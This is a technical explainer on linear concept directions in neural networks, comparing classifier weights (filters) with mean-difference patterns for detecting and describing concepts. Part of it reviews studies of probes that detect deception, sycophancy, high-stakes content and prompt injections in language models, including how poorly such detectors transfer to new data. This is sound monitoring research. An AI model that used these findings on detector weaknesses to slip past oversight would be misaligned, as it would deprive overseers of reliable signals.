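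Classifiers trained by optimisation face the same shortage of data. When there are fewer examples than coordinates, a linear boundary can almost always separate the groups, even if the labels are random. Logistic regression without a penalty then has no finite solution, because lengthening a separating weight vector always improves the fit. Sadeghi and Becker note that as the penalty shrinks to zero, the direction of the weights approaches the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the widest gap between the groups and depends only on the examples closest to the boundary. With unlimited data from Gaussian classes of equal covariance, logistic regression would instead give the Fisher direction.

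A strong penalty instead holds the weights near zero, so the model predicts nearly the same probability p for every example. The weights are then proportional to the sum of (tᵢ − p) xᵢ over the examples, which is a multiple of the mean difference. A heavily regularised logistic filter is therefore close to a pattern.

Support vector machines behave similarly in spaces with very many dimensions. Their weight vector is a weighted sum of the training examples on or inside the margin, called support vectors, with positive weights for one group and negative weights for the other. If the groups are the same size and every example has the same weight, this sum is a multiple of the mean difference. With 50 images per group, Schmalwasser and colleagues found that between 52% and 88% of the concept images were support vectors, depending on the network, as were between 79% and nearly 100% of the random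 images. This probably helps explain why their support vector machines had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 to 0.90 with the mean-based vectors, compared with the median of 0.23 to 0.30 for the language-model classifiers described earlier. Two studies of "filters" can test quite different vectors if they use different penalties or numbers of examples.

### Converted weights and the pattern of the label

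Regularisation can make the pattern of a classifier's score differ from the pattern of the label. If p is now the share of examples with the concept, the covariance of all the examples together is

Cov(x) = Σ + p (1 − p) a aᵀ

Multiplying w_λ by this matrix gives Σ(Σ + λI)⁻¹a plus a multiple of the mean difference a. The first term multiplies the component of a along each principal axis by s / (s + λ). This shrinks low-variance components more than high-variance ones, so the converted weights are pulled closer to the directions in which activations vary most.

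The two-channel example from Haufe and colleagues, with a filter along (1, 2) and a pattern along (1, 0), shows the size of this effect. Its τ is 0.585. The table assumes equal group sizes and no sampling error.

| Ridge term λ | Angle from filter to mean difference | Angle from converted weights to mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63° | 0° |
| 0.1 τ | 55° | 2° |
| τ | 22° | 4° |
| 10 τ | 3° | 5° |
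| Very large | 0° | 5° |

In the last row, the filter already equals the mean difference, and the conversion moves it away from that direction. This shift is small because the classes are far apart, so the multiple of *a* is large. If the classes were barely separable, the last angle would be 16°.

The weights of a support vector machine don't depend on examples that lie well beyond the margin, so its score is generally not the least-squares prediction of the label. Converting those weights into a pattern therefore may not give the mean difference, even without regularisation.

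Conversion can also return the label's pattern even when the classifier performs badly on new examples. With more coordinates than examples, a least-squares classifier with almost no penalty can reproduce its training labels exactly. Its scores on those examples are then the labels, so converting it on the same examples returns their mean difference. Using held-out examples for the conversion avoids this problem. If the question is about the concept and labels are available, computing the mean difference directly is simpler. Conversion is more useful for finding out what a particular classifier responds to.

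### Units, whitening and the causal inner product

Rescaling a coordinate changes the pattern and the filter in opposite ways, so the angle between them depends on the units. The pattern scales with the data and still describes the same movement of the activations. Pahde and colleagues describe the pattern as "invariant under feature scaling", which contradicts the proof in their own appendix. In their two-dimensional demonstration, the concept signal lies entirely on the axis that they stretch a thousandfold, so the pattern gets longer without turning. If the signal had been along (1, 1), the same stretch would have turned the pattern by almost 45°.

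Pahde and colleagues also tested preprocessing on the last convolutional layer of VGG16, using skin photographs and hand X-rays with artificial concepts. They centred the activations, divided each coordinate by its maximum, or did both. Scaling brought the filter closer to the true concept direction, but the pattern was closer in every case. They attribute the pattern's stability to the fact that a Pearson correlation doesn't depend on scale. However, the pattern is a covariance divided by the label's variance, so it keeps the units of the activation and does depend on scale.

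Scaling matters more with a penalty. A ridge term adds the same λ to every coordinate regardless of its units, so rescaling a coordinate changes how strongly the penalty acts on it and can change the scores too.

More generally, if an invertible matrix M defines new coordinates x′ = Mx, the pattern becomes M a and the filter becomes (M⁻¹)ᵀ w. The scores stay the same, but the angle between the two vectors usually changes. Whitening uses M = Σ^(−1/2), which turns the within-class covariance into the identity matrix. Both vectors then become Σ^(−1/2) a, so the 63° angle between them in the two-channel example drops to zero.

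Whitening doesn't remove the need to choose between the two directions, because the whitened vector has to be converted back before it can be used on the original activations. If it is used to shift an activation, it becomes Σ^(1/2) Σ^(−1/2) a = a, the mean difference. If it is used as weights to read an activation, it becomes Σ^(−1/2) Σ^(−1/2) a = Σ^(−1) a, the Fisher discriminant.

The causal inner product of Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch is another choice of coordinates. An inner product is a rule for measuring lengths and angles, and this one is designed to put concepts that can vary independently at right angles to each other. Park and colleagues estimate it for a language model from the inverse covariance of the model's output vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary. It connects a direction for probing with a direction for steering, much as Cov(x) connects a filter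 with its pattern. But it uses the spread of the vocabulary's vectors rather than the spread of activations on a concept's examples, so the two connections may differ. Sadeghi and Becker make their comparisons in the ordinary coordinates of the activation.

### How stable the estimates are

Sampling error can cause some of the gap between a filter and a pattern. Pahde and colleagues drew two classes of points in two dimensions with equal noise in all directions, so that the best filter and the pattern have the same direction. The weight vector of a support vector machine changed direction from one random seed to the next, while the mean difference stayed close to the correct direction. They used a hard-margin machine, which requires perfectly separable classes, so its poor results on noisier, overlapping points are weak evidence about the soft-margin versions in common use. They also list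 regularisation strength as a weakness of filters, but these experiments vary only the seed, the noise and the scale.

Schmalwasser and colleagues measured stability in eight real networks. For each concept they computed 30 vectors, each with a new set of random images, and averaged the cosine similarity between pairs. Across networks, the averages ranged from 0.75 to 0.91 for the mean-based vector, 0.59 to 0.70 for logistic regression, 0.13 to 0.53 for the support vector machine and 0.03 to 0.56 for the plain Fisher discriminant.

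These figures overstate the stability of the mean-based vector. The concept images stayed the same in all 30 repetitions, so every mean difference contained the same sampling error from the concept's average. If the two groups had equal noise and no true difference, the mean differences would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.5. The support vector machine's training also involved randomness, which makes it look less stable than it would if only the data varied.

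Brain-imaging studies have run the stricter test, in which the two estimates share no examples. Tian and Zalesky (2021), in *Machine learning prediction of cognition from functional connectivity*, predicted cognitive scores from the strength of 70,500 connections between brain regions. They drew 400 unrelated people, fitted a model to each half of the sample and compared the two sets of weights. They repeated this 100 times. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for none. Because they standardised the weights first, it equals the ordinary correlation between the two weight vectors.

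For crystallised intelligence, measured by a vocabulary test, the reliability of ridge regression weights was 0.15. Converting the weights raised it to 0.36, but its standard deviation across the 100 splits also rose, from 0.04 to 0.18. Refitting the model to the same people gave almost exactly the same weights, so the instability came from the choice of people, not the fitting procedure. Reliability was higher for sex, an easier label, at 0.34 before conversion and 0.53 after.

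Chen, Ooi and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability*, repeated the comparison with 5,260 children, 36 behavioural measures and 87,571 connections. They also correlated each connection separately with the measured behaviour. These correlations are essentially the pattern of the label with each connection put on a common scale, whereas the converted weights give the pattern of the model's prediction.

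| Study, measure and model | People per half | Raw weights | Converted weights | Separate correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and Zalesky, crystallised intelligence, ridge | 200 | 0.15 | 0.36 | Below 0.4 |
| Chen and colleagues, cognition, ridge | About 2,630 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Same study, cognition, kernel ridge | About 2,630 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Same study, personality, kernel ridge | About 2,630 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
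| Same study, mental health, kernel ridge | About 2,630 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

With kernel ridge regression, converted weights from 200 people per half were more reliable than raw weights from 2,630. The raw ridge weights were less reliable in the larger study than in the smaller one, perhaps because the children in the larger study had much shorter scans, or because its results are averaged over many measures that are hard to predict.

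The studies disagree about whether converted weights or separate correlations are more reliable. Chen and colleagues found the converted weights more reliable and write that this matches the earlier study, but Tian and Zalesky report that the separate statistics were the most reliable of all. Chen and colleagues suggest that regularisation pulls predictions toward the average, which makes them steadier than the measured behaviour. The algebra of conversion also makes converted weights lean toward the directions of greatest variation. These directions are easy to estimate consistently, so some of the weights' extra reliability may come from a consistent error.

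Chen and colleagues show why reliability alone can't rule this out. Let f be an estimate from one sample, f̄ its average over all possible samples, and f* the correct vector. Then

E‖f − f*‖² = ‖f̄ − f*‖² + E‖f − f̄‖²

Reliability concerns only the last term, so an estimate can be perfectly repeatable and still wrong. This would happen to the weights if a penalty were strong enough to push them all to zero. A confound can also make a mean difference repeatable but wrong.

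Kernel ridge regression's weights were more reliable for behaviours it predicted more accurately. Across the 36 behavioural measures, reliability correlated with prediction accuracy at 0.97 for the raw weights and 0.78 for the converted weights. Most of these behaviours were hard to predict, with average correlations between predicted and actual scores of only 0.07 to 0.25. Concept classifiers are usually far more accurate, so their weights may be more stable than the brain-imaging weights.

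### Checking an estimate with two halves

The same test works for a concept direction, given a set of labeled examples. The analyst randomly splits the positive and negative examples into two halves, computes the vector separately in each half, and takes the cosine similarity of the two vectors. Any λ has to be chosen separately within each half. Related examples, such as several crops of one photograph or both members of a matched pair, should go in the same half. Tian and Zalesky took a similar precaution by never drawing two people from the same family.

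Tian and Zalesky found that agreement between cross-validation folds overstates reliability. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight ninths of their examples.

For the mean difference, the split-half similarity also gives the estimate's approximate angle from the true vector. If the estimates from the two halves have a cosine similarity of r, the estimate from all the examples has a cosine similarity of about √(2r / (1 + r)) with the population mean difference. A split-half similarity of 0.5 means an error of about 35°, and 0.9 means about 13°. The formula doesn't apply to a regularised filter, because the filter's average over many samples can differ from the Fisher discriminant.

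The formula also assumes that the noise is spread over many directions. If a few coordinates have most of the variance, two vectors of pure noise can have a cosine similarity far from zero. Shuffling the labels within each half and repeating the comparison many times shows how large a similarity can arise by chance. Tian and Zalesky used such a baseline for their weights. If one or two coordinates dominate the similarity, standardising them before the comparison makes the test more informative, although this changes which direction the test evaluates.

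## Detecting a concept

We can use any direction v as a detector by comparing its score, vᵀx, with a threshold. A good direction puts the two groups' scores far apart relative to the spread within each group.

### Separation along a direction

Let a be the true mean difference and Σ the true within-class covariance, which leaves estimation error aside. Along v, the groups' average scores differ by vᵀa, and the scores within a group have variance vᵀΣv. The separation is the gap measured in standard deviations:

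sep(v) = vᵀa / √(vᵀΣv)

If the scores in each group are Gaussian, the separation determines how accurate the detector is. For a random example with the concept and a random one without it, the difference in scores has mean vᵀa and variance 2vᵀΣv. The probability that this difference is positive is

AUROC = Φ(sep / √2)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With groups of equal size and a threshold halfway between their means, the accuracy is Φ(sep / 2). Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, point out that the AUROC formula needs only the scores to be Gaussian, not the activations, and they found the scores in language models to be close to Gaussian.

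Putting the pattern a and the filter Σ⁻¹a in place of v gives

sep(pattern) = aᵀa / √(aᵀΣa)

sep(filter) = √(aᵀΣ⁻¹a)

No direction separates the groups better than the filter. The quantity vᵀa is the inner product of Σ^(1/2)v and Σ^(−1/2)a, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most the product of their lengths, √(vᵀΣv) and √(aᵀΣ⁻¹a). Dividing by the first length gives sep(v) ≤ √(aᵀΣ⁻¹a), which is the filter's own separation. The proof uses only means and covariances, so the result holds for activations of any distribution, although the conversion to AUROC may not.

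The pattern's loss depends on how the mean difference lies relative to the principal axes of Σ. Give each axis a weight equal to its share of the squared length of a, and let E denote the average over axes with these weights. If s is the variance along an axis, then

(sep(pattern) / sep(filter))² = 1 / (E[s] · E[1/s])

Let m and M be the smallest and largest variances. Every s lies between them, so (M − s)(s − m) ≥ 0, which rearranges to s + mM/s ≤ m + M. Averaging gives E[s] + mM E[1/s] ≤ m + M. Since the sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, E[s] · E[1/s] is at most (m + M)² / 4mM. With k = M/m, the condition number of the covariance matrix, this becomes the Kantorovich bound:

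(sep(pattern) / sep(filter))² ≥ 4k / (1 + k)²

For a condition number of 10, the pattern keeps at least 57% of the filter's separation. This guarantee falls to 20% for a condition number of 100 and to 2% for 10,000. The worst case occurs when the mean difference lies equally along the noisiest and quietest axes. If it lies along a single axis, the pattern loses nothing, whatever the condition number. The bound is therefore of little use for a network whose variances differ by factors of thousands, and the loss has to be measured.

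### The two-channel example in numbers

The second example from Haufe and colleagues shows what the loss means for a detector. The class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the pattern is (3, 0), or (1, 0) after rescaling. The covariance matrix has the rows (1.02, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15), and its determinant is 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.063. The filter is

Σ⁻¹a = (3 / 0.063) × (0.15, 0.30), which is proportional to (1, 2)

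The pattern's score is x₁ and the filter's score is x₁ + 2x₂. Adding 2x₂ leaves the gap between the groups' average scores at 3, because both groups have the same average x₂. But it reduces the variance from 1.02 to 1.02 + 4 × 0.15 − 4 × 0.30 = 0.42, because the two channels tend to move in opposite directions.

| | Pattern (1, 0) | Filter (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between average scores | 3 | 3 |
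| Variance within a group | 1.02 | 0.42 |
| Separation | 2.97 | 4.63 |
| Accuracy at the midpoint | 93.1% | 99.0% |
| AUROC | 0.982 | 0.999 |
| Detection rate at 1% false alarms | 74% | 99% |

The pattern makes between six and seven times as many errors as the filter at the midpoint threshold, even though their AUROCs look similar. At a threshold that allows 1% false alarms, the pattern misses about a quarter of the examples with the concept. Haufe and colleagues report the same contrast as correlations with the class label, 0.92 for the filter's score and 0.83 for channel 1 alone. The covariance matrix has a condition number of about 20, so the bound guarantees that the pattern keeps at least 43% of the filter's separation, and it actually keeps 64%.

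A correction that needs less computation divides each coordinate of the mean difference by that coordinate's variance and ignores the correlations. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) describes this diagonal discriminant as the end point of one form of shrinkage. The diagonal version would not help here, because the filter's whole advantage comes from the correlation between the channels. The mean difference is zero on channel 2, so the diagonal version gives that channel no weight and equals the pattern.

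### The gap in trained networks

In three language models, Sadeghi and Becker found that their best regularised filter had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out text about truthfulness and sentiment, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean-difference pattern. If the scores are Gaussian, these figures correspond to separations of about 2.5 to 2.9 for the filter and 0.4 to 1.7 for the pattern. At the low end, the pattern kept only about an eighth of the filter's separation, a much smaller share than in the two-channel example.

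Other results suggest that the choice hardly matters. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) compared logistic regression weights with the mean difference at every layer of two language models. For compassion, the average cosine similarity was 0.99 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.98 in Qwen3.6-27B, and for honesty it was 0.94 and 0.80. These values correspond to angles of 8 to 37 degrees, compared with the 73 to 77 degrees reported earlier for other language-model classifiers.

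Herbster and colleagues trained logistic regression on only 50 scenarios per trait, each with one response of each kind. So few examples may have kept the weights near the mean difference. The weights and the mean difference were least similar for honesty in Qwen, where the two groups of responses overlap most. They suggest that such overlap turns the decision boundary further from the mean difference, and that logistic regression may therefore be preferable for concepts that are hard to separate.

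However, a filter and a pattern with high cosine similarity can still differ in how well they detect a concept. Suppose the pattern is the mean difference, (1, 0.2), and the two coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 0.1 and 10. The filter is then proportional to (10, 0.02). The cosine similarity between the two is 0.98, but the filter has an AUROC of 0.99 and the pattern 0.85. The pattern does worse because its second entry, though small, adds noise from a coordinate with a hundred times the variance of the first.

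Ying and colleagues propose a similarity that takes this into account by weighting the comparison with the data covariance:

uᵀ Cov(x) v / √(uᵀ Cov(x) u · vᵀ Cov(x) v)

The weighted similarity of u and v is the correlation between the scores they give to the same activations. The researchers trained logistic detectors on one dataset, tested them on another, and measured their similarity to a detector trained on the second. The weighted similarity explained at least 93% of the variation in AUROC in every condition, while ordinary cosine similarity explained as little as 6%. Comparing the scores of a pattern and a filter, or simply their AUROCs, is therefore a better way to tell whether the pattern can replace the filter than measuring the angle between them.

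### Deception, high stakes and sycophancy

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared the two kinds of detector on three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each behaviour, they trained the detectors on one dataset, then tested them on held-out examples from that dataset and on at least one other dataset.

- For deception, the training examples came from 306 true facts. Each fact appeared once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive, and the detector read only the words of the fact. One new test, AI Liar, also uses identical replies in honest and deceptive contexts. In the other, Roleplaying, the replies themselves differ.
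- High-stakes examples were synthetic single messages about serious or trivial situations. The new test used real conversations with several turns.
- Sycophantic replies agreed with a professor's false claim, while candid ones stated the truth. Candid replies included cases where the professor was right, so agreement alone did not give the answer away. The new test moved from subjects such as geography and translation to arithmetic.

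A language model processes text as tokens, or word pieces, and each token has its own activation. The researchers either averaged the scores of all the relevant tokens or used only the last one's score.

| Behaviour and test set | Logistic, all tokens | Mean difference, all tokens | Logistic, last token | Mean difference, last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, same dataset | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.948 |
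| Deception, AI Liar | 0.974 | 0.992 | 0.818 | 0.959 |
| Deception, Roleplaying | 0.706 | 0.654 | 0.554 | 0.669 |
| High stakes, same dataset | 0.993 | 0.962 | 0.968 | 0.885 |
| High stakes, real conversations | 0.774 | 0.737 | 0.686 | 0.687 |
| Sycophancy, same dataset | 0.970 | 0.928 | 0.975 | 0.976 |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic | 0.825 | 0.802 | 0.847 | 0.879 |

On the training dataset, logistic regression was better or practically equal in every comparison, with a lead of up to 0.08. On the four new datasets, the better method depended on which tokens were used. Logistic regression led on three of them when all tokens were used, but with only the last token, the mean difference led on three and tied on the fourth. Its lead on AI Liar was 0.14, but that dataset has only 54 examples and the confidence intervals overlap. Its lead of 0.115 on Roleplaying, which has 742 examples, is more reliable.

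Bajwa and Poesio conclude that logistic regression detects deception and high stakes best, but that the ranking reverses for sycophancy. They compare the best detector of each kind across all the ways of combining tokens. When the detectors used all tokens, logistic regression was better for sycophancy too. The ranking reverses because sycophantic and candid replies follow the same template and differ mainly at the end, so detection works best at the last token. Another detector, which learned how much weight to give each token, was never the best on the new datasets.

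The researchers made the comparison at the layer where the mean difference performed best, which favours the pattern. They also standardised the activations for logistic regression but not for the mean difference, so some of the classifier's advantage may come from rescaling the coordinates rather than from cancelling correlated distractors.

AUROC also doesn't show how poorly all these detectors would work as alarms on new data. At a 1% false alarm rate, the logistic detector with all tokens caught 86% of high-stakes messages from its own dataset, and the mean difference caught 40%. On real conversations, the logistic detector caught 5% and the mean difference caught 2%.

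The same study tested three of the directions for steering and measured their effects using the model's own yes-or-no assessment of a transcript. The mean difference had the strongest effect for deception and high stakes, while the detector with learned token weights was strongest for sycophancy.

### When the distractors change

The proof that the filter is the best detector assumes that new activations have the same mean difference and covariance as the old ones. If they change to a* and Σ*, a fixed direction v has the separation

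vᵀa* / √(vᵀΣ*v)

A filter computed from the old Σ is not guaranteed to maximise this. Its weights cancel the distractors in the training data, and if those distractors change, the same weights may add noise. In the two-channel example, suppose the means and variances stay the same and only the covariance between the channels changes. The pattern uses only channel 1, so its score is unaffected.

| Covariance of the channels in new data | Filter's separation | Filter's AUROC | Pattern's separation | Pattern's AUROC |
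|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30, as in training | 4.63 | 0.999 | 2.97 | 0.982 |
| −0.15 | 2.97 | 0.982 | 2.97 | 0.982 |
| 0 | 2.36 | 0.952 | 2.97 | 0.982 |
| +0.30 | 1.79 | 0.897 | 2.97 | 0.982 |

The filter loses its whole lead once half of the covariance has gone.

Patterns have a corresponding weakness when a confound changes. In the earlier case of two correlated concepts at right angles, with a noise variance of 0.01, the pattern includes 0.6 of the second concept's direction, while the filter includes hardly any of it. If the correlation between the concepts reverses in new data, the pattern's separation falls from 5.1 to 2.4, but the filter's falls only from 10.1 to 9.7. Theory alone therefore can't determine which detector transfers better, because that depends on whether the distractors or the confounds change more.

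Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, come close to changing only the distractors. They had a language model rewrite the same medical questions and answers in four styles. For each of four models, they trained detectors of correct answers on textbook prose and tested them on all four styles. The averages below come from their results for each model.

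| Writing style | Logistic regression, average AUROC | Mean difference, average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook (training style) | 0.776 | 0.754 |
| Patient's question | 0.737 | 0.723 |
| Colloquial | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| Clinical note | 0.673 | 0.731 |

Logistic regression stayed slightly ahead in two of the new styles, but the mean difference did better on clinical notes in all four models. Those notes consist of abbreviations and sentence fragments, and the logistic detector transferred worst to them. The contrast between styles was greater when the detectors instead used the first token of the model's answer, with logistic regression ahead by 0.072 on textbook prose and behind by 0.118 on clinical notes.

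Mishra and colleagues suggest that the penalty on the logistic weights ties them too closely to the textbook style. That explanation is doubtful because a stronger penalty moves the weights towards the mean difference, the direction that did better. The covariance correction is a more likely cause.

Moving a detector from one language model to another also changes the distractors. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) used a rotation to match the activations of pairs of models on 600 unlabelled sentences, then moved detectors between the models without retraining. The match is imperfect, so a direction with little noise in the first model may have more in the second. The mean difference did better than logistic regression on three of the four main tasks and tied on the other. On a test of distinguishing unsafe requests from safe ones, its AUROC was 0.97, compared with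 0.91 for logistic regression.

Their results for TruthfulQA, a set of questions with true and false answers, isolate the effect of the covariance. They compared the plain mean difference with a Fisher discriminant shrunk until only a tenth of the covariance correction remained. Removing that last tenth lowered the AUROC from 0.93 to 0.87 in the original model but raised it slightly, from 0.81 to 0.82, after transfer to another model, so the correction helped only in the original model.

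The same study also has a clear counterexample in detecting prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a model's input to hijack it. Alpman and Altun trained on one dataset and tested on another while also changing the model. Logistic regression scored 0.835 and the mean difference scored 0.781.

The method for computing a filter also matters. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), the Fisher discriminant and logistic regression were about equally accurate on artificial data with a misleading feature, but the Fisher discriminant did much better on the minority of examples where that feature pointed the wrong way. It gave the feature almost no weight after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression relied on it until it had thousands. In another setting in the paper, the Fisher discriminant did worse on both kinds of data. Comparing logistic regression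 with the mean difference therefore tests the method for computing the filter as well as the covariance correction.

These differences are usually smaller than the loss from applying a detector to different data. When Mishra and colleagues moved their logistic detector to a different collection of medical exam questions, its AUROC fell by 0.21. The lie detectors in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) averaged 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on other types. Beyond about 560 training examples, more data made them better on the type they were trained on but worse on the others, which is consistent with their learning features specific to one type of lie.

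A detector can perform poorly on new tasks even when the information it needs is still present. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), deception detectors had AUROCs of 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606 on three new tasks. Detectors trained on those tasks, using only 100 high-variance directions, reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. Each task therefore had a better linear detector that training on the original data had not found.

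It is better to choose the ridge penalty on data that differ from the training set in the way that future data will. Alpman and Altun found that choosing the penalty by accuracy on the original model made it too weak for transfer. An analyst with several datasets can hold out each in turn and keep the penalty that does best on the held-out data, including the mean difference among the candidates. The threshold should be chosen with the same care, since Mishra and colleagues found that, for one model, the best cutoff on the detector's probability ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across writing styles.

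### Predicting from concept scores

A post-hoc concept bottleneck model uses detection as a step towards another prediction. Its predictor sees only the scores cᵢ = vᵢᵀx for a list of concepts:

y = β₀ + u₁c₁ + u₂c₂ + …

The weights uᵢ are supposed to explain the prediction in terms of named concepts. According to Pahde and colleagues, the concept vectors usually come from support vector machines, so they are filters.

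The heartbeat example, where channel 1 records s + d and channel 2 records only the heartbeat d, shows why filters suit this purpose. If "signal" is the only concept on the list, its pattern gives the score s + d. The predictor can't remove the heartbeat from this score because it doesn't receive channel 2, whereas the filter removes the heartbeat before the score reaches the predictor.

Adding "heartbeat" to the list solves the accuracy problem but not the problem of explanation. The heartbeat's pattern is (1, 1), which gives the score s + 2d. The predictor can now recover the signal as

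2(s + d) − (s + 2d) = s

The predictor gives "heartbeat" a weight of −1, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the heartbeat counts against the prediction. The filters give s and d as separate scores, so with them the predictor needs weights of only 1 and 0.

Pahde and colleagues say that more precise directions could improve many uses of CAVs, but they test only two applications, sensitivity testing and model correction. For bottleneck models, they lean towards filters. Even with filters, the predictor is itself a backward model, so when the concepts on the list are correlated or their scores share noise, a weight uᵢ can again serve to cancel something rather than to show that the concept matters.

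## Describing how a concept is represented

People also use concept directions to describe a network, and an "explanation" can then mean either which neurons carry the concept or which neurons a given detector depends on. A neuron here is a single coordinate of the activation. It carries the concept if its average differs between examples with and without the concept, and the pattern shows which neurons do. The filter shows which neurons the detector depends on, meaning the ones it would perform worse without.

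The two can disagree even when both vectors are known exactly. In the two-channel Gaussian example, the pattern is (1, 0) and the filter is (1, 2). The pattern's zero is correct, because channel 2 has the same average in both classes. Yet the detector makes more errors without that channel:

| Change to the input | Accuracy of the filter |
|---|---|
| None | 99.0% |
| Channel 2 fixed at its average | 93.1% |
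| Channel 2 taken from another random example | 88.1% |
| Channel 1 fixed at its average | 50% |

Holding channel 2 constant lowers accuracy by about six points because the detector can no longer cancel the noise in channel 1. Swapping in another example's value lowers it by about eleven because the detector then adds unrelated noise to its score. The table also shows that a channel with a larger weight can have a smaller effect on accuracy. Channel 2 has twice the weight of channel 1, but the detector is useless without channel 1.

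The reverse mismatch occurs when neurons duplicate one another. Suppose a third channel contains a copy of channel 1 plus some independent noise. It carries the concept, so its entry in the pattern is as large as channel 1's. But it adds no information beyond what channel 1 supplies, so the best filter gives it a weight of zero, and removing it does not reduce accuracy.

Neither the filter nor the pattern can be used directly to rank neurons. A pattern's entries have the units of the activations, so a neuron with a large range can have a large entry even if the concept shifts its activation only slightly relative to its usual variation. Dividing each pattern entry by the neuron's within-class standard deviation shows how clearly that neuron separates the groups by itself.

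An accurate linear detector, whatever its weights, shows that a layer contains a concept, or something correlated with it, in a linearly readable form. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, similarly write that a decoder can help reveal whether a brain region contains particular information in a format the decoder can exploit. A detector's accuracy does not show whether the network's later layers use the information it detects.

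### The dispute over suppressor variables

Statisticians call a variable like channel 2 a suppressor, which has no relation to the label by itself but improves prediction by cancelling noise in other variables. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should give suppressors any importance.

Haufe and colleagues consider weight on a suppressor misleading because a reader will take it as a sign that the variable is related to the process under study. Haufe, Rick Wilming and others have since extended this criticism to newer explanation methods. They derived how a range of popular methods would behave on two Gaussian classes with correlated noise, and found that most would give the suppressor nonzero importance. On this view, such a method could lead a doctor to look for a disease in a measurement unrelated to it.

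The opposing view is that an explanation of a model should be true to the model. The detector in the example uses channel 2, so an explanation that gave this channel zero importance would be wrong about the detector. Similarly, a band-aid detector might use neurons for skin colour to cancel the effect of skin colour on other neurons. If the training photographs covered only a few skin colours, the cancellation may fail on others. The filter's weights on the skin-colour neurons would be a clue to this weakness, which a correct pattern would not show.

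In 2020, Hugh Chen, Joseph Janizek, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee described a similar choice between being "true to the model" and "true to the data", and argued that it depends on the application. The same seems true here, since suppressors should be counted when the goal is to know when a detector will fail, but not when it is to know what a concept does to the activations. Either way, it is a mistake to read a filter's weights as showing where the concept is. Reporting both the filter and the pattern makes that mistake less likely, because a neuron with a clear weight in the filter and almost none in the pattern is probably a suppressor.

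In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) studied how often the mistake matters in practice. They used partly simulated recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain, so they knew which features contained the signal. They varied the signal-to-noise ratio and the share of features that contained the signal. Some conditions produced no false positives (features that received weight without containing any signal), and in most conditions a false positive was unlikely to have a high weight.

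This suggests that a filter's largest weights are often a reasonable guide to where a signal is, even if its small weights are not. But the two-channel example shows that the largest weight can fall on a suppressor. The result also may not hold for neural networks, where the noise has a different structure. In the language models described earlier, the typical filter was more than 70 degrees from the pattern, so much of its length must lie in directions that don't describe the concept's effect.

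### Comparing directions with edited images

Pahde and colleagues tested which vector better describes a concept's effect on the activations of image networks. They used three sets of images in which they could add or remove the concept:

- In photographs of skin, they added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images.
- In X-rays of children's hands, they increased the brightness of 20% of the images in one age group.
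- In FunnyBirds, a set of synthetic birds, they defined each of ten classes by one part, such as a red wing of a particular shape, and chose the other parts at random.

They trained networks on these images, which encouraged the networks to use the concepts. To find the true direction for each image, they subtracted its activation without the concept from its activation with it. For the birds, they removed the concept by replacing the defining version of the part with another, randomly chosen one. They calculated the cosine similarity between each concept vector and the true direction for each image, and averaged over images. They also used AUROC to measure how well each vector detected the concept.

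The pattern was significantly closer to the true direction than the weights of a support vector machine were, in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three datasets. The support vector machine was better at detection. ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0 showed the same trends.

The test favours patterns because its "true direction" is a difference between activations with and without the concept. Averaged over all the image pairs, this difference is exactly the pattern for those pairs. A filter has to differ from this direction whenever doing so helps to cancel noise, so its lower score doesn't show that it detects the concept poorly.

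Analysts usually have to compute patterns from unpaired examples, where confounds and sampling error could have left the pattern further from the true direction than the filter was. The experiment shows that this did not happen for the concepts tested, most of which were easy to insert cleanly. This supports using patterns to describe how activations move, but it doesn't show that patterns are better explanations in every sense.

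The highest possible similarity score also depends on the concept. If adding the concept moves different images in different directions, no single vector can match them all. For example, if it moves two images at right angles to each other, the best possible average is 0.71. A moderate score may therefore mean that the concept has no single direction, not that the estimate is poor.

Pahde and colleagues also looked at the neurons with the largest absolute entries in each vector. For each neuron, they found the images in which it was most relevant to the network's output and cropped them to the relevant region. For the timestamp, the pattern's top neurons responded to timestamps, while some of the filter's top neurons responded to other things. Pahde and colleagues describe the filter as picking up noisy neurons, but the images alone aren't enough to tell whether these neurons have large weights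 because of estimation error or because they cancel distractors. Removing them and retraining the detector would help distinguish the two, since accuracy on new images should fall only if the neurons had been useful.

### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

A pattern for a whole layer doesn't show which parts of an input image caused a prediction. Kindermans and colleagues developed two methods for this, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which apply patterns to every neuron in a network. PatternNet estimates the signal that the network detected in the image, and PatternAttribution estimates how much each part of that signal contributed to the output.

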